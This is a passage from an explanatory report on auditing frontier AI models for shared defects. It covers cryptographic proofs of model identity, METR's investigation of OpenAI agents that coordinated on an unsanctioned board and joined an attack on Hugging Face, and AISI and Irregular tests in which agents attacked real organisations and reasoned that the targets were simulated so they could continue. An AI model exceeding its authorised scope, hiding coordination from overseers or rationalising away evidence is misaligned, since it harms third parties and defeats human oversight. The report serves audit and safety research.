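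With supervised remote queries, the auditor sends prompts to a model that stays on the developer's computers. An auditor could also send a weight-based detector for the developer to run on its private models, much as NIST ran the TrojAI teams' detectors. The auditor should also ask the developer to run the detector on a copy of one of those models with a planted fault, as a positive control.

Secure hardware reduces the need to trust the developer's staff. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory while a program runs, and signs a statement of which program it loaded. Two rival developers could load their weights onto such a machine and let an approved program check whether their models have the same faulty row in their vocabulary tables. The program would output only yes or no, so neither company would see the other's weights. The answer is reliable only if the chip's protections hold,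 and researchers have broken such protections several times. The signed statement also doesn't show that the developers loaded the weights they actually use.

### Proving which model answered

A cryptographic proof can address part of that last problem. In November 2026 Anthropic's security researchers and their collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that proves a particular model produced a particular answer. The provider first publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint of the model's weights. It then attaches a zkSNARK to each answer. A zkSNARK is a short proof that a calculation was done correctly, and it does not reveal the secret numbers used in the calculation. The check fails if the answer came from other weights.

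The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one graphics processor handles about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. At these rates, an audit with 200 such requests would be feasible, with 39 minutes to prepare the model, about half an hour to generate the proofs and about an hour to check them. Proving every answer to customers would take far more computing time, because the proofs take roughly 70 to 95 times as much graphics-processor time as normal processing of the same text.

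Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists several limits of FlashProve, which matter more to an auditor than its cost. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, works only with mixture-of-experts models (which use a fraction of their weights for each token), and reveals the model's architecture. Its proofs also cover a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and picks words without randomness, and commercial services normally do neither.

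Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers compared 192 answers from ordinary processing with the whole-number version's first choices, and none matched at every position. A looser check accepts some deviations but gives weaker assurance.

Even a perfect proof, like a signature, would establish only a model's identity. An evaluator could still use it to confirm that the model under test is the one customers use.

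### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations, spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they could and couldn't see.

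They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, an internal one, after the incident, so they could not query it to test whether it would behave the same way again.

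OpenAI chose the first batch of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. When the investigators pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI supplied a second batch of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for use of the message board, and the investigators substantially expanded and revised their findings. They then checked whether their data was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. An auditor could check an inventory of models in much the same way.

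Of the 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 came from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least two of OpenAI's models took part. The counts don't show which model was more prone to do so. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and a comparison would require knowing how many of them ran each model and how difficult their tasks were.

Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, analyse most of them. Its agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and the investigators expect that others remain. Models from the same company can make the same mistakes, so having another developer's model also read the transcripts would have been a useful safeguard. Anthropic had a related problem when one of its automatic monitors read a Claude model's transcript, accepted the model's mistaken reasoning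 and did not raise an alarm.

The agreement covered seven questions about the incident. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern, the two things an auditor of shared defects would most want to know. METR had earlier proposed that such investigations trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and, according to The Decoder, acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

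### AISI's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can run the same test on models from rival developers, under conditions unavailable to the public. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times across seven models. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of the runs, the agents took a total of 19 harmful or unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations.

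| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the first two models is weaker evidence of a difference between them than it looks, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and some later agents found and used what an earlier one had left online. If the runs had been independent, a gap at least this large would have arisen by chance about 2% of the time. The five other models averaged only nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in a quarter of its runs has about an 8% chance of completing nine without an incident.

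AISI had full records of the agents' actions and controlled the test environment, which is more than METR had at OpenAI. Its published account does not mention inspecting weights or training records. AISI could therefore show that two developers' models had behaved similarly in the same test, but not that the behavior had a common cause.

AISI also found that its own faulty prompt had led the agent in some runs to conclude that no permitted solution existed. This can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs an agent went beyond what was permitted even though it had the instructions it needed.

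### One contractor, four developers

Incidents in tests run by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for several developers, are harder to interpret. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all reached real organisations during exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to CTV News. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* quoted an Irregular spokesperson as saying that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases involved "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". The spokesperson would not say whether other clients had been affected. When Google's case became public in September, ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) quoted Irregular as saying that it was the same problem.

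Correcting the test environment would have prevented every one of these incidents, so by the working test for shared defects, the common cause was a fault in that environment and not a defect in the four developers' models. But the fault only gave the models an opportunity, which they used in different ways.

Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the real internet, but reasoned that it was in a simulation and also continued. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Google says that Gemini also stopped in all three of its cases. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that the company therefore doesn't regard them as misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions.

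Three stops are weak evidence, because a model that stopped only 37% of the time would still stop three times in a row about one time in 20. A single stop can be even more misleading. When Anthropic restarted its research model from earlier points in a transcript where it had stopped, the model carried on with the attack in most of the reruns.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models, partly because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Google's public explanation, that Gemini mistook the websites for part of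 the test, may rest on the same kind of evidence.

### Separating the test from the model

The chance of harm in a test is the chance that a faulty set-up gives the model an opportunity to do harm, multiplied by the chance that the model takes it. Repairing the set-up makes such opportunities less likely but doesn't change how likely the model is to take one. To measure that likelihood, an auditor has to give several models the same opportunity many times each in a sealed copy of the environment, changing one condition at a time.

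| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nearly all models act out of scope with the faulty prompt, and hardly any with a corrected one | The set-up explains most of the behaviour |
| Models differ widely in the same set-up | Some models have a stronger tendency than others |
| One model acts out of scope in test environments built by different organisations | The tendency belongs to the model |
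| The behaviour stops when the prompt states what is off limits | The model mainly misunderstood the task |
| Models with a common training ingredient behave this way, and otherwise similar models without it don't | The tendency is a shared defect |

Anthropic has run part of this programme. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 reacted more to permission, and was much less likely to proceed with the attack when given hints that nobody had authorised it. The two models seem to have different weaknesses, although both proceeded in the original incidents.

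In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. The set-up was the same, so the difference must come from the models. The absolute rates are less certain, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

Mythos 5 also acted against real targets in AISI's exercise, which a different organisation had built and which intentionally allowed internet access. Together with Anthropic's experiments, this is good evidence that Mythos 5 tends to act this way. The evidence that different developers' models share this tendency is much weaker. Nobody has published a test of all four developers' models in the same sealed environment. Irregular has worked with all four and could supply the tasks, but another organisation should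 run them because Irregular has an interest in the result.

Showing a common cause would be harder still. Anthropic examined its training data and its models back to the Claude 4 series without finding a single root cause for the biased reasoning. Adding more alignment exercises to training did reduce the bias. Outsiders may get further. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period.

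### What the law can require

The European Union has the clearest power to compel access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

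The Commission can use Article 92 when the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Act generally doesn't apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, so it wouldn't cover many of the checkpoints and research models in a full inventory. It also doesn't require the Commission to compare developers, though the Commission could ask several of them the same questions about, say, a data set they had all used.

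California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would let people report auditors' misconduct. Such a register could make audits more trustworthy, but it would not give auditors access to any model.

In the United States, access to private models has depended largely on agreements. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department had agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their most powerful models before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The announcement later disappeared from the department's website. In September Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These are promises by individual companies, and evaluators embedded in one company would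 see only that company's models.

None of these laws, agreements and pledges requires anyone to compare models across developers. The closest precedent is a voluntary assessment in February and March 2026, in which METR examined the risks of agents working inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's summary of that work, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, each company answered a detailed questionnaire and gave METR access to its most capable internal model. An audit of shared defects could use the same arrangement, but the auditor would need each company's full inventory and would have to draw the sample itself.
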